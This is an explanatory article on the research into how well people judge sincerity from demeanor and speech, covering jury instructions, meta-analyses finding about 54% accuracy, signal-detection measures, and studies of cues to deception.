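# How accurately people judge sincerity from demeanor and speech

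## What a judgment of sincerity is and how experiments test it

People regularly have to judge whether someone means what they say, often with little to go on besides the words and how the person delivers them. A statement is sincere when it matches what the speaker believes, feels or intends. Demeanor is how the speaker looks and sounds while making it, such as their gaze, fidgeting, tone of voice and apparent confidence. Since at least the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people can tell sincere statements from lies by watching and listening to strangers. In these experiments, people typically judge about 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

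Many institutions rely on people judging sincerity more accurately than that. *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection*, a 2010 review by Vrij, Granhag and Porter, mentions employers who want to know whether candidates are as capable as they claim, customs officers questioning travelers who say they have nothing to declare, and detectives weighing alibis. Courts have put the expectation in writing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) quotes the model instructions that federal trial judges in the Eighth Circuit, a group of seven central US states, could read to criminal juries in 2002. Jurors were to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" and "manner of testifying".

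Similar wording survives in the Eighth Circuit's *Manual of Model Criminal Jury Instructions* (2023), where an optional passage for the start of a trial lists "the manner of the witness while testifying" among eight things to consider. The other seven are the witness's intelligence, chance to see or hear the events, memory and motives, any earlier statement that differs, the reasonableness of the testimony, and its fit with other evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts publishes an instruction derived in part from that one. In a 1996 juvenile case, available on FindLaw, the Eighth Circuit's appeal judges found nothing wrong with using witnesses' looks and smiles toward either party to assess their credibility.

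Some people inside the legal system disagree. The federal trial judge Mark Bennett, writing in Judicature's *The Changing Science on Memory and Demeanor* (2017), points out that faith in demeanor is one of the historical reasons for live testimony, the rule against hearsay and the constitutional right to confront witnesses. He thinks the research has undermined that faith. Since 2014 he has instructed his jurors that shifty eyes, stammering and a failure to look someone in the eye do not necessarily go with deception. Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expression, makes a narrower complaint in *Comments on Problems in the Current Federal Instructions to Juries* (2013). He writes that "appearance", a factor in an older Ninth Circuit instruction, is probably the most misleading one and a source of stereotypes.

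### Truth, belief and professed feeling

A juror who says "I believed her" could mean three quite different things.

The juror could mean that what the witness said was true, but an honest witness can be wrong. Bennett describes a study of people with exceptionally detailed memories of their own lives, some of whom falsely remembered seeing news film of United Flight 93 crashing on September 11, 2001. No such film exists, so their reports were sincere but false. Vrij and colleagues define deception as an attempt to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue, which excludes misremembering. By this definition, a liar can also say something true by accident. A suspect who makes up the story that his brother was out of town has lied even if the story turns out to be true.

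The juror could mean that the witness believed her own testimony. Most experiments test sincerity in this sense, because a researcher can arrange to know what a participant believes. Someone who has just watched a film knows what was in it, and someone with a coin in her pocket knows it is there. If the researcher asks her to deny it, she knows that what she says is false. Researchers can be a little less sure about opinions, since the only record of what a participant really thinks is usually what she said before she had any reason to lie.

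Or the juror could mean that a feeling, attitude or intention was real, such as remorse or loyalty to a former employer. This is much harder to score, as an early and influential attempt shows. For *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969), Ekman and Friesen searched films of 120 interviews with 40 psychiatric inpatients, along with ward records and later conversations with the patients, for cases of someone hiding how she felt. They could be certain that deception had occurred, and specify what the patient was concealing, in only three interviews. Even then, they admitted some uncertainty about what she had really withheld, which could probably never be fully resolved. They also allowed for self-deception, in which a person hides a feeling from herself, so a patient who says she is well, and feels that she is, may be wrong without lying.

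Researchers can check only some statements of intention. In one study that Vrij and colleagues describe, passengers at an international airport told the truth or lied about the trip they were about to take. But a promise of loyalty may be sincere when it is made and broken a year later, so later conduct doesn't settle whether the speaker meant it. Vrij and colleagues listed lies about future activities as a gap in the research. Bond and DePaulo excluded from their analysis studies in which people judged a speaker's emotional state, including emotions that the speaker was trying to conceal. Their 54% accuracy figure is therefore mainly evidence about whether people can tell that a speaker believes a claim. Applying it to remorse or loyalty seems plausible, but those experiments don't test that.

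### The standard experiment

The design has changed little over the decades. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The researcher recruits senders, the people who will make the statements, and assigns them to lie or to tell the truth. They may talk about a film, an object in their pocket, some missing money, or their opinion on a controversial issue. In a more elaborate version from 2006, participants went to a shop either to buy something or to steal a wallet, and an interviewer then asked all of them about the visit.
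2. The researcher records the statements, usually on video with sound, and prepares a set of short clips. Normally half are lies.
3. Other participants, the judges, watch or listen to each clip and answer "lie" or "truth". In some studies they rate honesty on a scale instead.
4. The researcher compares each answer with what the sender was in fact doing.

In the typical study that Bond and DePaulo found, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, one from each of 16 senders, and a message lasted 52 seconds. Their analysis covers 384 groups of judges, of which 343 heard equal numbers of lies and truths. Most of the judges were college students, and nearly all were seeing the sender for the first time, with no sample of the person's ordinary behavior for comparison.

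The advantage of this design is that the researcher knows which statements are lies. In a real police interview, someone has to establish this afterwards from DNA, medical evidence or a reliable eyewitness, and often no one can. The design is less realistic, however, because the senders lie at an experimenter's request and have little to lose if the lie fails.

Some researchers have tried to raise the stakes. In a 1997 experiment by Mark Frank and Paul Ekman, participants could "steal" $50 and keep it if the interviewer believed their denial. If the interviewer caught them lying, they lost both the $50 and their hourly fee, and some also risked up to an hour on a cold metal chair in a cramped, dark room with random blasts of very loud noise. Vrij and colleagues note that even these stakes may not compare with those a murder suspect or a smuggler faces, and that ethical limits make it hard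 to raise them further. They also defend ordinary experiments by noting that most lies in daily life are low-stakes.

Another difference from the courtroom, at least as important, is that a judge watching a clip can't ask questions or check the story against anything. The judge was the person the sender was talking to in only 33 of the 384 groups. Jurors don't ask many questions either, but they hear lawyers cross-examine the witness and they hear the other evidence. So the standard experiment is a poor model of a whole trial, but it measures fairly cleanly how much a listener can tell from a stranger's demeanor and words alone, which is what the instruction about a witness's manner concerns.

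### Percentage correct, bias and discrimination

The simplest score is the percentage of statements that a judge classifies correctly. It depends on how well the judge separates lies from truths, but also on how readily the judge says "true" and how many of the statements are lies.

A judge who answers "true" every time scores 50% in the standard experiment, where half the statements are lies. If the base rate, meaning the share of all the statements that are lies, falls to one in ten, the same judge scores 90% without detecting any lies. This is why researchers usually show equal numbers of lies and truths, or else average the score for lies with the score for truths.

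The base rate of lies also affects how likely an accusation is to be right. Suppose a judge believes 70% of truths and catches 50% of lies. If 50 of 100 statements are lies, the judge catches 25 of them and wrongly calls 15 truths lies, so 25 of the 40 accusations, or about 63%, are right. If only 10 of the 100 are lies, a judge with the same skill catches 5 of them and wrongly calls 27 truths lies, so 5 of the 32 accusations, or about 16%, are right.

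Truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence or the share of true statements warrants. If half the statements are lies and a judge answers "true" to 70% of all the statements, the judge shows truth bias. People in these experiments show it on average. One explanation is Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they hear until something prompts suspicion. A biased judge will appear good at recognizing truths and bad at recognizing lies, so accuracy on either kind alone is not a good measure of the ability to tell them apart.

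To measure ability apart from the leaning, researchers borrow a statistic called d′ ("d-prime") from signal detection theory, which deals with picking out weak signals against noise:

d′ = z(share of truths believed) − z(share of lies believed)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. In this model, every statement gives the judge some impression of honesty. Impressions vary, but truths seem slightly more honest on average than lies, so the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves, with the one for truths a little to the right. The judge says "true" whenever the impression passes some threshold, which is lower for more trusting judges. Moving the threshold changes how often the judge says "true", but it doesn't change the distance between the curves. d′ is that distance, measured in standard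 deviations. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell lies from truths.

Here are two invented judges, each of whom hears half lies and half truths.

| | Truths believed | Lies believed | Statements judged true | Percentage correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting judge | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 |
| Suspicious judge | 40% | 20% | 30% | 60% | −0.25 − (−0.84) = 0.59 |

The trusting judge and the suspicious judge are equally good at telling lies from truths, but the trusting judge catches 40% of the lies and the suspicious judge catches 80%. A police force that tested recruits only on lies would hire the suspicious judge, who disbelieves most honest people.

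A judge with the same d′ of 0.59 but no bias would get about 61.6% correct, slightly more than either judge in the example. Bias has little effect on accuracy in real data too. Across the 207 groups of judges for which Bond and DePaulo could calculate both measures, percentage correct and d′ correlated at .988. Percentage correct is therefore a reasonable substitute for d′ in most of these experiments, as long as the base rate stays at one half.

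### The leakage hypothesis

The idea that demeanor can reveal a lie rests on an assumption, according to a chapter from the National Academies Press, that a person who knowingly lies enters a different psychological state from a person telling the truth, and that an observer can see or hear the difference in their behavior. Ekman and Friesen developed this into a specific theory that distinguishes leakage, which reveals the concealed information itself, from deception clues, which reveal only that the person is hiding something. For example, a flash of anger across a smiling face would be leakage, while restless feet might be only a deception clue.

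They argued that people control best the parts of the body that others watch and comment on. The face gets most of the attention, so people learn to manage it and can deceive best with it, apart from expressions so brief that an untrained observer usually misses them. Hardly anyone comments on a person's feet, so people pay little attention to their own. The legs and feet should therefore be the best source of leakage, with the hands in between.

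Ekman and Friesen's own evidence was slight. In one of the three interviews, a patient recovering from an acute psychosis claimed to be well, though her psychiatrist thought she was not, and she later agreed. Ekman and Friesen showed the silent film to 27 people who saw only her head and 28 who saw only her body. Of those who saw her head, 70% described her as cheerful and 18% as tense, compared with 11% and 68% of those who saw her body. The gap is striking, but it comes from one patient, and the viewers were describing an impression, not deciding whether she was lying. Ekman and Friesen acknowledged that they had not compared her body with her words or shown which movements produced the impression. They also expected some people, including actors, diplomats and successful used-car salesmen, to leak very little.

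The theory does give some support to judging sincerity in the courtroom. Ekman and Friesen ranked testifying before a jury as a guilty prisoner among the hardest situations in which to deceive, because both sides know that honesty is in question and the jurors can concentrate on watching. But jurors benefit only if the guilty behave differently from innocent people under the same pressure. Vrij and colleagues point out that an innocent defendant who fears that nobody will believe him may feel the same emotions as a liar.

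## Pooled experiments on unaided judges

The standard experiment can measure how often observers mistake a frightened but honest person for a liar, or a calm liar for an honest person. By 2005 psychologists had run many versions of it, and their results varied. Bond and DePaulo combined the results in a meta-analysis, which pools many studies statistically to estimate an overall average and look for conditions that raise or lower it. They found 206 usable documents, 133 published and 73 unpublished, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 senders. The largest earlier review drew on 39 studies.

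The analysis was meant to measure how well people judge unaided, so it left out studies in which judges had training in lie detection, instructions about what to attend to, polygraph records, or a formal system for scoring statements. It also left out judges who already knew the sender (the person being judged), anyone under 17, senders who played an imaginary character, and experiments that used only lies or only truths. In most of the remaining studies, people judged a short clip of a stranger on the spot. In about 40% of the groups, the senders had some special incentive to be believed, but only about 12% of the groups of judges had one to answer correctly.

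### The average, in percentages and in counts

Across 292 groups of judges who gave plain lie-or-truth answers, the mean accuracy was 53.98%. The middle half of the groups scored between about 50% and 58%, and fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. Giving more weight to the more precise results lowers the mean to 53.46%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.31% to 53.59%. People in these experiments almost certainly do only a little better than guessing.

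For 207 groups, Bond and DePaulo could score truths and lies separately. On average, judges correctly classified 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies. If an average judge heard 100 truths and 100 lies, the results would look like this:

| | Judged true | Judged a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 truths | 61 | 39 |
| 100 lies | 52 | 48 |

The judge gets 109 of the 200 right, compared with about 100 for someone tossing a coin. Of the judge's 87 accusations, 48 (55%) are correct and 39 are against people who told the truth.

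Truth bias lowers the number of lies caught, since the judge calls 113 of the 200 statements true. Catching 48 of the 100 lies therefore doesn't show that people are worse than a coin at spotting lies. Across experiments, groups that caught more lies also tended to believe fewer truths (a correlation of −.53). The mean d′ was 0.24, which under the bell-curve model behind d′ means that if a judge compared one random truth with one random lie, the truth would seem more honest about 57% of the time.

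The group averages ran from 31% to 73%, but most of the extreme results came from small numbers of judgments, and the larger experiments had similar averages. In the largest, a 1986 study by DePaulo and Pfeiffer, 161 judges made 64 judgments each and got 54.30% right. Bond and DePaulo estimated that chance differences in who served as judges accounted for about 45% of the variance between groups. Removing that variance leaves a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points in the real averages. If those averages follow a bell curve, about 95% of experimental settings would produce an accuracy between 45% and 63%.

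The average also does not seem to result from selective publication. Accuracy was 53.19% in published studies and 53.75% in unpublished ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Bond and DePaulo wrote that researchers repeatedly blame low accuracy on some feature of earlier experiments, correct it, and occasionally report a rate of around 70%. They thought random variation best explained these high rates.

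### Why the same data give a medium-sized effect

Bond and DePaulo also reported their result in a way that sounds much more favorable to the judges. They calculated a standardized mean difference, written d, which is a different statistic from d′. For lie-or-truth answers it is:

d = (share of truths judged true − share of lies judged true) ÷ standard deviation across judges

Across all 384 groups, including those that rated honesty on a scale, the weighted mean d was 0.39. This would put lie detection above the 60th percentile of 474 effects compiled from social psychology, where 0.40 counts as medium. Bond and DePaulo therefore called the ability nontrivial.

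Judges believed 61.34% of truths and 52.45% of lies, a gap of 8.9 points. This gap is consistent with both 54% accuracy and a d of 0.4, because d compares the gap with the variation from one judge to the next. In a typical experiment a judge hears only eight truths, so one judge might believe four and another six, a difference of 25 points that could easily be luck. A d of 0.4 implies a standard deviation across judges of about 22 points.

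The size of d therefore depends partly on the length of the test. If all judges had exactly average ability and truth bias, their scores would differ only by luck. With eight truths and eight lies per judge, the standard deviation would be about 17 points and d about 0.5. With 32 of each, luck would even out more, so the standard deviation would halve and d would double to about 1.0, even though the judges would still be right 54% of the time.

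d′ is smaller because it compares the same difference with the variation between individual statements, which doesn't shrink when the test gets longer. For someone deciding whether to believe one witness, d′ and the percentage are the relevant measures. A d of 0.39 is a good reason for a psychologist to think there is something to study, but it doesn't make a juror's impression any more reliable.

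The preprint *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyzes 32,776 judgments from 14 experiments with 2,349 people in five countries. It describes the same apparent paradox, in which performance can look poor in absolute terms but well above chance in statistical terms, depending on the analysis.

Judges also show little skill when they rate honesty on a scale. Across 107 groups of raters, Bond and DePaulo found a d of only 0.34, slightly less than for lie-or-truth answers. Earlier reviews that relied partly or wholly on such ratings had reported d values between 0.86 and 1.14, which would make lie detection one of the stronger effects in social psychology.

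### Seeing, hearing and reading

The average could hide conditions in which people do well. To find them, Bond and DePaulo compared results within experiments that had varied a condition, for example by showing the same statements with and without sound. These comparisons are the better evidence because everything else stays the same. Bond and DePaulo also compared averages across experiments, which gives far more data but mixes in any other differences between the experiments. The table shows these averages, weighted by precision.

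| Condition | Correct | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Sender has no special motivation | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| Sender has a motive to be believed | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| Sender has no time to prepare | 53.2% | 56.3% |
| Sender has time to prepare | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| Judge has no earlier exposure to sender | 53.4% | 56.1% |
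| Judge has earlier exposure to sender | 54.2% | 58.4% |
| Judge watches sender talk to someone else | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Judge talks with sender | 52.3% | 65.3% |

The medium made the clearest difference to accuracy. People who watched silent video did barely better than chance. In controlled comparisons, silent video gave lower accuracy than video with sound (d = 0.44, 58 comparisons), sound alone (d = 0.37, 34 comparisons) and written transcripts (d = 0.28, 10 comparisons). The transcript result rests on few comparisons, but it casts doubt on the value of demeanor, since readers can't see the speaker's face or hear any hesitation in the voice.

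Judges who had video with sound were barely more accurate than judges who had sound alone (d = 0.06 across 47 comparisons), and the difference could be chance. Accuracy from transcripts didn't differ reliably from accuracy with sound, so these data don't show that tone of voice adds much either. Most of the judges' small advantage over guessing seems to come from the words.

These results also bear on Ekman and Friesen's idea that a liar controls the face but gives the lie away through the body. Judges who saw only the face did no better than chance (d = 0.01), as the theory predicts. But judges who saw only the body did no better (d = −0.15), and for judges who saw both, d was 0.12. Only nine groups had seen the body alone, so Bond and DePaulo concluded that nobody had yet properly tested the claim about the body.

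### Motivation, preparation and familiarity

DePaulo had earlier proposed that wanting to be believed makes people worse at lying, because the effort to seem honest backfires. The 42 controlled comparisons, from 20 studies, give this some support, since judges could tell lies from truths slightly more easily when senders were motivated to be believed (d = 0.17). But comparisons across different experiments show no reliable increase in the percentage of correct judgments.

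Motivation more consistently makes people look dishonest, even when they are telling the truth. In silent video, judges believed 54.4% of statements by unmotivated senders and 46.8% of statements by motivated ones. Motivation made no reliable difference when judges only heard the sender. Bond and DePaulo explain this by a stereotype of the liar as someone anxious and ashamed, who fidgets and avoids eye contact. Someone desperate to be believed can match this stereotype whether or not they are lying. Bond and DePaulo did not present the meta-analysis as a test of this explanation, and the comparison is between different experiments. But if this explanation is right, the people with the most to lose from being disbelieved are at a particular disadvantage when others judge them by how they look.

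Rehearsing may give a witness an advantage, but in the pooled evidence it is close to zero. In 24 comparisons, judges were slightly more accurate with senders who had no time to plan (d = 0.14), and prepared statements seemed slightly more truthful. Averages across experiments weakly suggest the opposite for both findings.

Earlier exposure to the sender helps more. In 21 comparisons within experiments, judges with earlier exposure scored 55.91%, and judges without it scored 52.26%. This suggests that knowing how someone normally behaves is useful, and jurors who listen to a witness for a whole day gain some of that knowledge. Even so, the better-informed judges were wrong 44% of the time. Familiarity also seems to make people more trusting. After adjusting for other differences between the experiments, Bond and DePaulo estimated that judges with earlier exposure called 62% of statements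 true, compared with 55% for judges without it.

Talking with the sender makes people more trusting but not reliably more accurate. Conversation partners called about 65% of statements true, while people watching from outside the conversation called about 56% true. Eleven studies compared the two groups directly and found no reliable difference in how well they separated lies from truths. Professionals whose jobs expose them to lies did no better than other people who judged the same statements.

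### Differences between judges and between senders

An average of 54% could also come from a minority of very good judges and many who are guessing. In 2008 the same two psychologists published a second meta-analysis to test this possibility. It covered 247 samples of judges from 142 studies, with 19,801 judges and 2,945 senders, according to Bower's *Lie defectives* in the magazine Science News.

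On short tests, some judges get impressive scores by luck. Suppose every judge had the same 54% chance of judging a clip correctly. On a test of 16 clips, about 7 in every 100 judges would still get at least 12 right, a score of 75% or more. An experimenter who tested 100 people and looked only at the top seven might think she had found people who were unusually good at detecting lies. If she tested those seven on new clips, they would be right about 54% of the time on average.

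The 2008 analysis estimated how much judges' scores would vary on an infinitely long test, where luck would even out. It found that very little variation would remain. According to Bower, individual accuracy clustered near 54%, and the highest scores were no higher than the best expected from guessing. Judges did differ in how readily they judged others truthful. Maureen O'Sullivan, a psychologist who had studied high scorers, objected that real differences in accuracy appear if researchers choose the right people and the right kind of lie.

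Senders varied much more than judges did. Charles Bond told Bower that "deception judgments depend more on the liar than the judge." Some people seem honest whether they are lying or telling the truth, and others seem dishonest either way. Judges believed liars with a credible manner more often than truth tellers without one.

This helps to explain how a juror can feel quite sure about a witness and have little chance of being right. Different observers may all have the same strong impression of a witness because her manner really is calm and open. Their agreement would be evidence of her honesty only if calm and open people lied less in that situation. It does not protect against a credible liar, since everyone makes the same mistake.

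### The dispute about unconscious detection

Some psychologists think people have a fairly good intuition about honesty, but that deliberate thought spoils it by bringing in false beliefs about how liars behave. If so, asking "lie or truth?" would be a poor way to measure that intuition. Bond and DePaulo's average doesn't test this view, because they excluded studies that inferred judgments of deception from indirect responses.

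To show an unconscious advantage, an indirect measure has to do better than direct answers on the same scale. Beating chance isn't enough, because direct answers are also significantly better than chance, with a d of about 0.4. Supporters sometimes contrast a statistically significant result on an indirect measure with the 54% accuracy of direct answers, which is an unfair comparison.

In 2020, Mariëlle Stel and colleagues had participants adopt a facial expression associated with distrust (squinting) or trust (widening the eyes) and judge truths and lies from nonverbal behavior. The researchers expected distrust to encourage conscious thought, which would make people rely more on false beliefs about liars. Participants in the trust condition rated liars as more deceitful than truth tellers, with a d of 1.07. Those in the distrust condition rated truth tellers as more deceitful, with a d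 of −0.89 in the first experiment and −2.09 in the second.

Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, doubted both the finding and the explanation. An effect of −2.09 is about five times the size of the usual one and in the opposite direction. False beliefs about gaze, blinking or posture can't easily explain it, because those behaviors are almost unrelated to lying. Relying on an irrelevant cue should push accuracy toward 50%, and accuracy would fall far below that only if people mistook a strong sign of honesty for a sign of lying.

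Stel and van Dijk replied in *Response* that the pooled studies weren't comparable because they hadn't made anyone distrustful. They distinguished distrust (expecting bad motives) from suspicion (being unsure about someone's motives). They also pointed out that people do have one cue backwards, since they think liars move their hands more and research suggests liars move them less. They acknowledged that false beliefs accounted for only part of the effect they had found. Levine cited a 2005 training experiment, of which he was an author, as evidence that teaching people the wrong cues doesn't produce below-chance accuracy, but Stel and van Dijk cited the same experiment as an example of below-chance accuracy.

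Levine has the better argument about the size of the effect. Only 27.8% of participants mentioned hand movements, and a weak cue used by a minority could hardly produce such a large reversal. He argues that the result depends on which senders an experimenter happens to use. Intuition is right about liars who look dishonest and honest people who look honest, but wrong about smooth liars and awkward honest people. Most experiments have fewer senders than judges, so one small set may contain mainly people whose manner fits their honesty, while another contains mainly people whose manner misleads. Intuition would then look accurate in one laboratory and inaccurate in another. Levine predicts that the effect should average out across a large set of senders.

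That prediction comes from his truth-default theory, and his commentary reports no new experiment to test it. But it fits the 2008 finding that senders differ far more than judges do. Until someone shows that unconscious judgments are more accurate across many senders, there is little reason to trust a gut feeling about a witness over a considered opinion.

### Adults judging children

Children ought to be easier to judge than adults, because they have less practice at lying and are still developing the memory and self-control needed to keep a false story straight. Bond and DePaulo excluded senders under 17, so Gongola (2016), in *Detecting Deception in Children*, a master's thesis at the University of California, Irvine, pooled the research on child senders. It covers 45 experiments with 7,893 adults and 1,858 children aged 3 to 15.

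In one common design, an experimenter tells a child not to look at an exciting toy behind her, then leaves her alone with it. Most children who look deny it afterwards. Adults then watch recordings of the children's answers and decide who is lying. In other experiments, an adult coaches children to describe an event that never happened to them, such as a dog bite or a museum visit, or to conceal something they saw an adult do.

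Adults judging whether children were lying were right 54.3% of the time. They correctly classified 59.7% of truths and 49.4% of lies, almost the same pattern as in judgments of adults. Their accuracy did not differ reliably between lies the children had made up themselves and lies an adult had coached them to tell. Adults who felt more confident were barely more accurate (a correlation of .07).

Adults may judge the honesty of younger children more accurately. Their average accuracy was 60% for children aged 3 to 5, 57% for those aged 6 to 9, and 52% for those aged 10 to 15. But the overall test for an age difference fell just short of statistical significance, and only five studies had compared all three age groups. Gongola called this analysis exploratory. Even if the 60% figure holds up, adults would still misjudge the youngest group about 40% of the time.

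In the one study where mothers judged their own children, nearly every mother whose child told the truth believed the child. This was the highest score for truths in the set, but a mother who believed everything her child said would score just as well.

### Estimates since 2006

The 54% figure is now two decades old, but newer work hasn't changed it, and researchers were still citing a figure of about 54% in January 2026. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data from the perspective of truth-default theory, without pooling new experiments.

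The usual estimate, Bond and DePaulo's, still depends on experiments reported between 1941 and 2005, half of them in documents from 1994 or earlier. Gongola's meta-analysis partly checks whether that estimate is out of date. Half of its experiments date from 2007 or later and the people being judged are all children, yet its average is within half a percentage point of Bond and DePaulo's.

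## Measurements of how liars behave

Listeners may learn so little from a stranger's words and manner because they overlook the signs of lying or because there are few signs to notice. Judgment experiments can't easily separate these explanations, so researchers also measure the senders' behavior directly.

The senders usually lie or tell the truth on instruction, as in the standard experiment. Sometimes researchers instead find recordings of real statements whose truth later came out. Coders then go through the recordings. They count blinks, hand movements and details in the story, time the pauses and the eye contact, and measure the pitch of the voice. They may also rate overall impressions, such as how nervous the sender seems. Psychologists call any such feature a cue if it differs between lies and truths, or if people think it does. Finally, the researchers compare the average for lies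 with the average for truths:

d = (average in lies − average in truths) ÷ standard deviation of the cue

A positive d means that liars show more of the cue. Pitch is one of the better-established cues, with a d of 0.21, so liars' voices are slightly higher on average, but their range overlaps almost completely with that of truth-tellers. If pitch follows a bell curve, someone who measured it perfectly and judged everyone above the midpoint between the two averages to be lying would be right about 54% of the time, no more often than the average judge.

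### The 2003 meta-analysis

The pitch figure comes from *Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003), which pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 120 samples. According to *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), nearly 75% of those cues had no link to lying, and most of the others had only a weak link.

Researchers had measured some of the 158 cues only a few times. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, lists the 26 cues measured in at least ten studies, eight of which differed reliably between lies and truths. Liars gave fewer details (d = −0.30), sounded more uncertain (0.30), seemed more nervous (0.27) and had tenser (0.26) and higher-pitched voices. They also fidgeted a little more (0.16), illustrated their speech with fewer gestures (−0.14) and had slightly less pleasant faces (−0.12). Six of these eight differences varied between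 studies by more than chance would explain. Half of the 26 cues, including eye contact, smiling, hand movements and pauses filled with "um" or "er", had a d between −0.03 and 0.03.

DePaulo and colleagues report that liars are generally less forthcoming than truth tellers, tell less compelling stories, make a worse impression and are more tense. Their stories also contain fewer ordinary imperfections. For example, liars may avoid stopping to correct themselves because it sounds bad.

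Across 28 studies, liars moved their feet and legs very slightly less than truth tellers did (d = −0.09), and the difference could be due to chance. This is discouraging for Ekman and Friesen's theory that the feet give liars away because people don't bother to control them. Counting movements is a crude test of the theory, since Ekman and Friesen cared about what a movement meant as well as how often it happened. Still, a juror would learn almost nothing about a witness's honesty from how much the witness's feet moved.

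### What people believe about liars

*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes a survey by the Global Deception Research Team in 58 countries. In 51 of them, the belief about liars that people mentioned most often was that their gaze is different, typically that they look away. People in other surveys also expect liars to fidget, shift their posture, stumble over words and speak in a higher voice. The 2003 data support only the higher voice and, weakly, the fidgeting. Eye contact, one of the best-studied cues in the field, has a d of 0.01 across 32 samples.

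Surveys record what people say they look for when judging whether someone is lying, but people often don't know how they reach a judgment. Someone may say that liars avoid eye contact, yet believe a witness who stares at the floor because her story makes sense. The surveys therefore don't show that people detect lies badly because they look for the wrong things, as many researchers concluded for years. If that explanation were right, teaching people the right cues would make them more accurate.

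### Wrong cues or weak cues

Hartwig and Bond tested the explanation by looking at which senders judges disbelieved. They collected 153 samples, with 4,638 senders and 18,837 judges, in which researchers had measured both a sender's behavior and how dishonest the sender seemed. They could then compare how strongly each cue correlated with being judged a liar and how strongly it correlated with lying, using the data of DePaulo and colleagues for the second. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

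| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| More details | −.20 | −.37 |
| More plausible story | −.11 | −.47 |
| Inconsistent or ambivalent account | .19 | .49 |
| Uncertain voice | .14 | .43 |
| Nervous impression | .12 | .30 |
| Looking away | .05 | .28 |
| Eye contact | .00 | −.15 |
| Smiling | .00 | −.02 |
| Pleasant face | −.05 | −.44 |
| Competent impression | −.02 | −.59 |

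Judges rely on gaze less than the surveys imply. They tend to disbelieve people who look away, but 30 of the 66 cues were more strongly related to their judgments. An implausible or inconsistent story mattered more than gaze, though people seldom mention it when asked how to spot a liar.

Judges also tended to use cues in the right direction. Across 57 cues, those more strongly linked to lying were generally more strongly linked to being judged a liar, with a correlation of .59. Because the two sets of figures came largely from different studies, Hartwig and Bond repeated the comparison in 25 samples where researchers had measured both. The correlation averaged .72 but ranged from −.68 to .97, and judges were more accurate in the samples where it was higher.

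Judges' larger error is to treat cues as far more informative than they are. On average, cues were related nearly three times as strongly to judgments of lying as to actual lying. After Hartwig and Bond scaled down the relationships with judgments to allow for this, the two relationships differed reliably for only one of the 57 cues, arm movements.

People don't judge from one cue at a time, so Hartwig and Bond also used a method called the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people infer something they can't see from imperfect signs. It requires two statistical formulas. One predicts from several cues at once whether a sender is lying, and the other predicts from the same kind of cues whether judges will think so. Judges' accuracy, expressed as a correlation, is then approximately the product of three numbers:

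accuracy = how well cues predict lying × how well cues predict judgments × how closely the two predictions agree

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The first number, which measures how well the cues predict lying, is the smallest, so it limits accuracy the most. If training taught judges to weigh the cues exactly as the best formula does, the .93 would become 1, but accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. Judges who also applied that formula with perfect consistency would reach .36, the most the cues allow. If judges stayed as they are but lying were as predictable as the things people judge in other lens-model research, where the first number averages .80, accuracy would rise to about .47. The analysis therefore suggests that people fail mainly because the cues are weak, rather than because they rely on the wrong ones.

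The match of .93 is the least certain number in the equation. Hartwig and Bond calculated it indirectly, by dividing the accuracy of .21 by the other two numbers, which come from different collections of studies, and by assuming that what one formula misses is unrelated to what the other misses. Replacing that assumption with a typical value from other fields lowers the match to between .73 and .86. Under the original assumption, an accuracy of .15 instead of .21 would imply a match of .66. These uncertainties leave more room for judges' mistakes than .93 suggests, but they do not change the low value for how well cues predict lying.

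Hartwig and Bond's claim that people rarely rely on the wrong cues also seems a little too generous. Seeming incompetent was the strongest correlate of being judged a liar, but it had almost no relationship with lying in the three samples that measured it, which included only 90 people. The evidence on pleasant faces is better, with 635 people. Judges gave great weight to facial pleasantness too, though it barely differed between liars and truth tellers. Such errors may barely affect average accuracy but still be very unfair to a witness who seems slow or has an unfriendly face.

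Hartwig and Bond think that people's intuitions about liars are better than their stated theories, and the contrast between gaze and plausibility supports this. But the analysis doesn't show that gut feelings are accurate, because it covers ordinary judgments of honesty, which are right about 54% of the time. People with sensible intuitions can still be wrong nearly half the time if the available signs are poor.

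### Beliefs about words

Since the more useful cues seem to lie in what people say, someone with accurate beliefs about verbal cues might be a better judge. Bogaard and colleagues tested this with 246 people recruited internationally. For each of 17 features of speech, such as contradictions or details about places, participants first said whether liars show more of it than truth tellers, less, or the same amount. They then judged whether eight statements about bad experiences, such as an accident or a crime, were true. Half of the eight were invented. The statements came from a pool of 28, with one true and one false story from each of 14 people.

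Participants were right about 5.5 of the 17 features on average, according to the researchers' classification of earlier evidence. They recognized that contradictions suggest lying, but about 60% thought that liars correct themselves more often, while earlier research points the other way. They disagreed about detail, with 35% saying liars give less, 37% saying they give more, and 27% seeing no difference. Yet in the lens-model data, judges tended to disbelieve people who gave few details. This contrast fits the suspicion that people's stated rules are a poor guide to how they judge.

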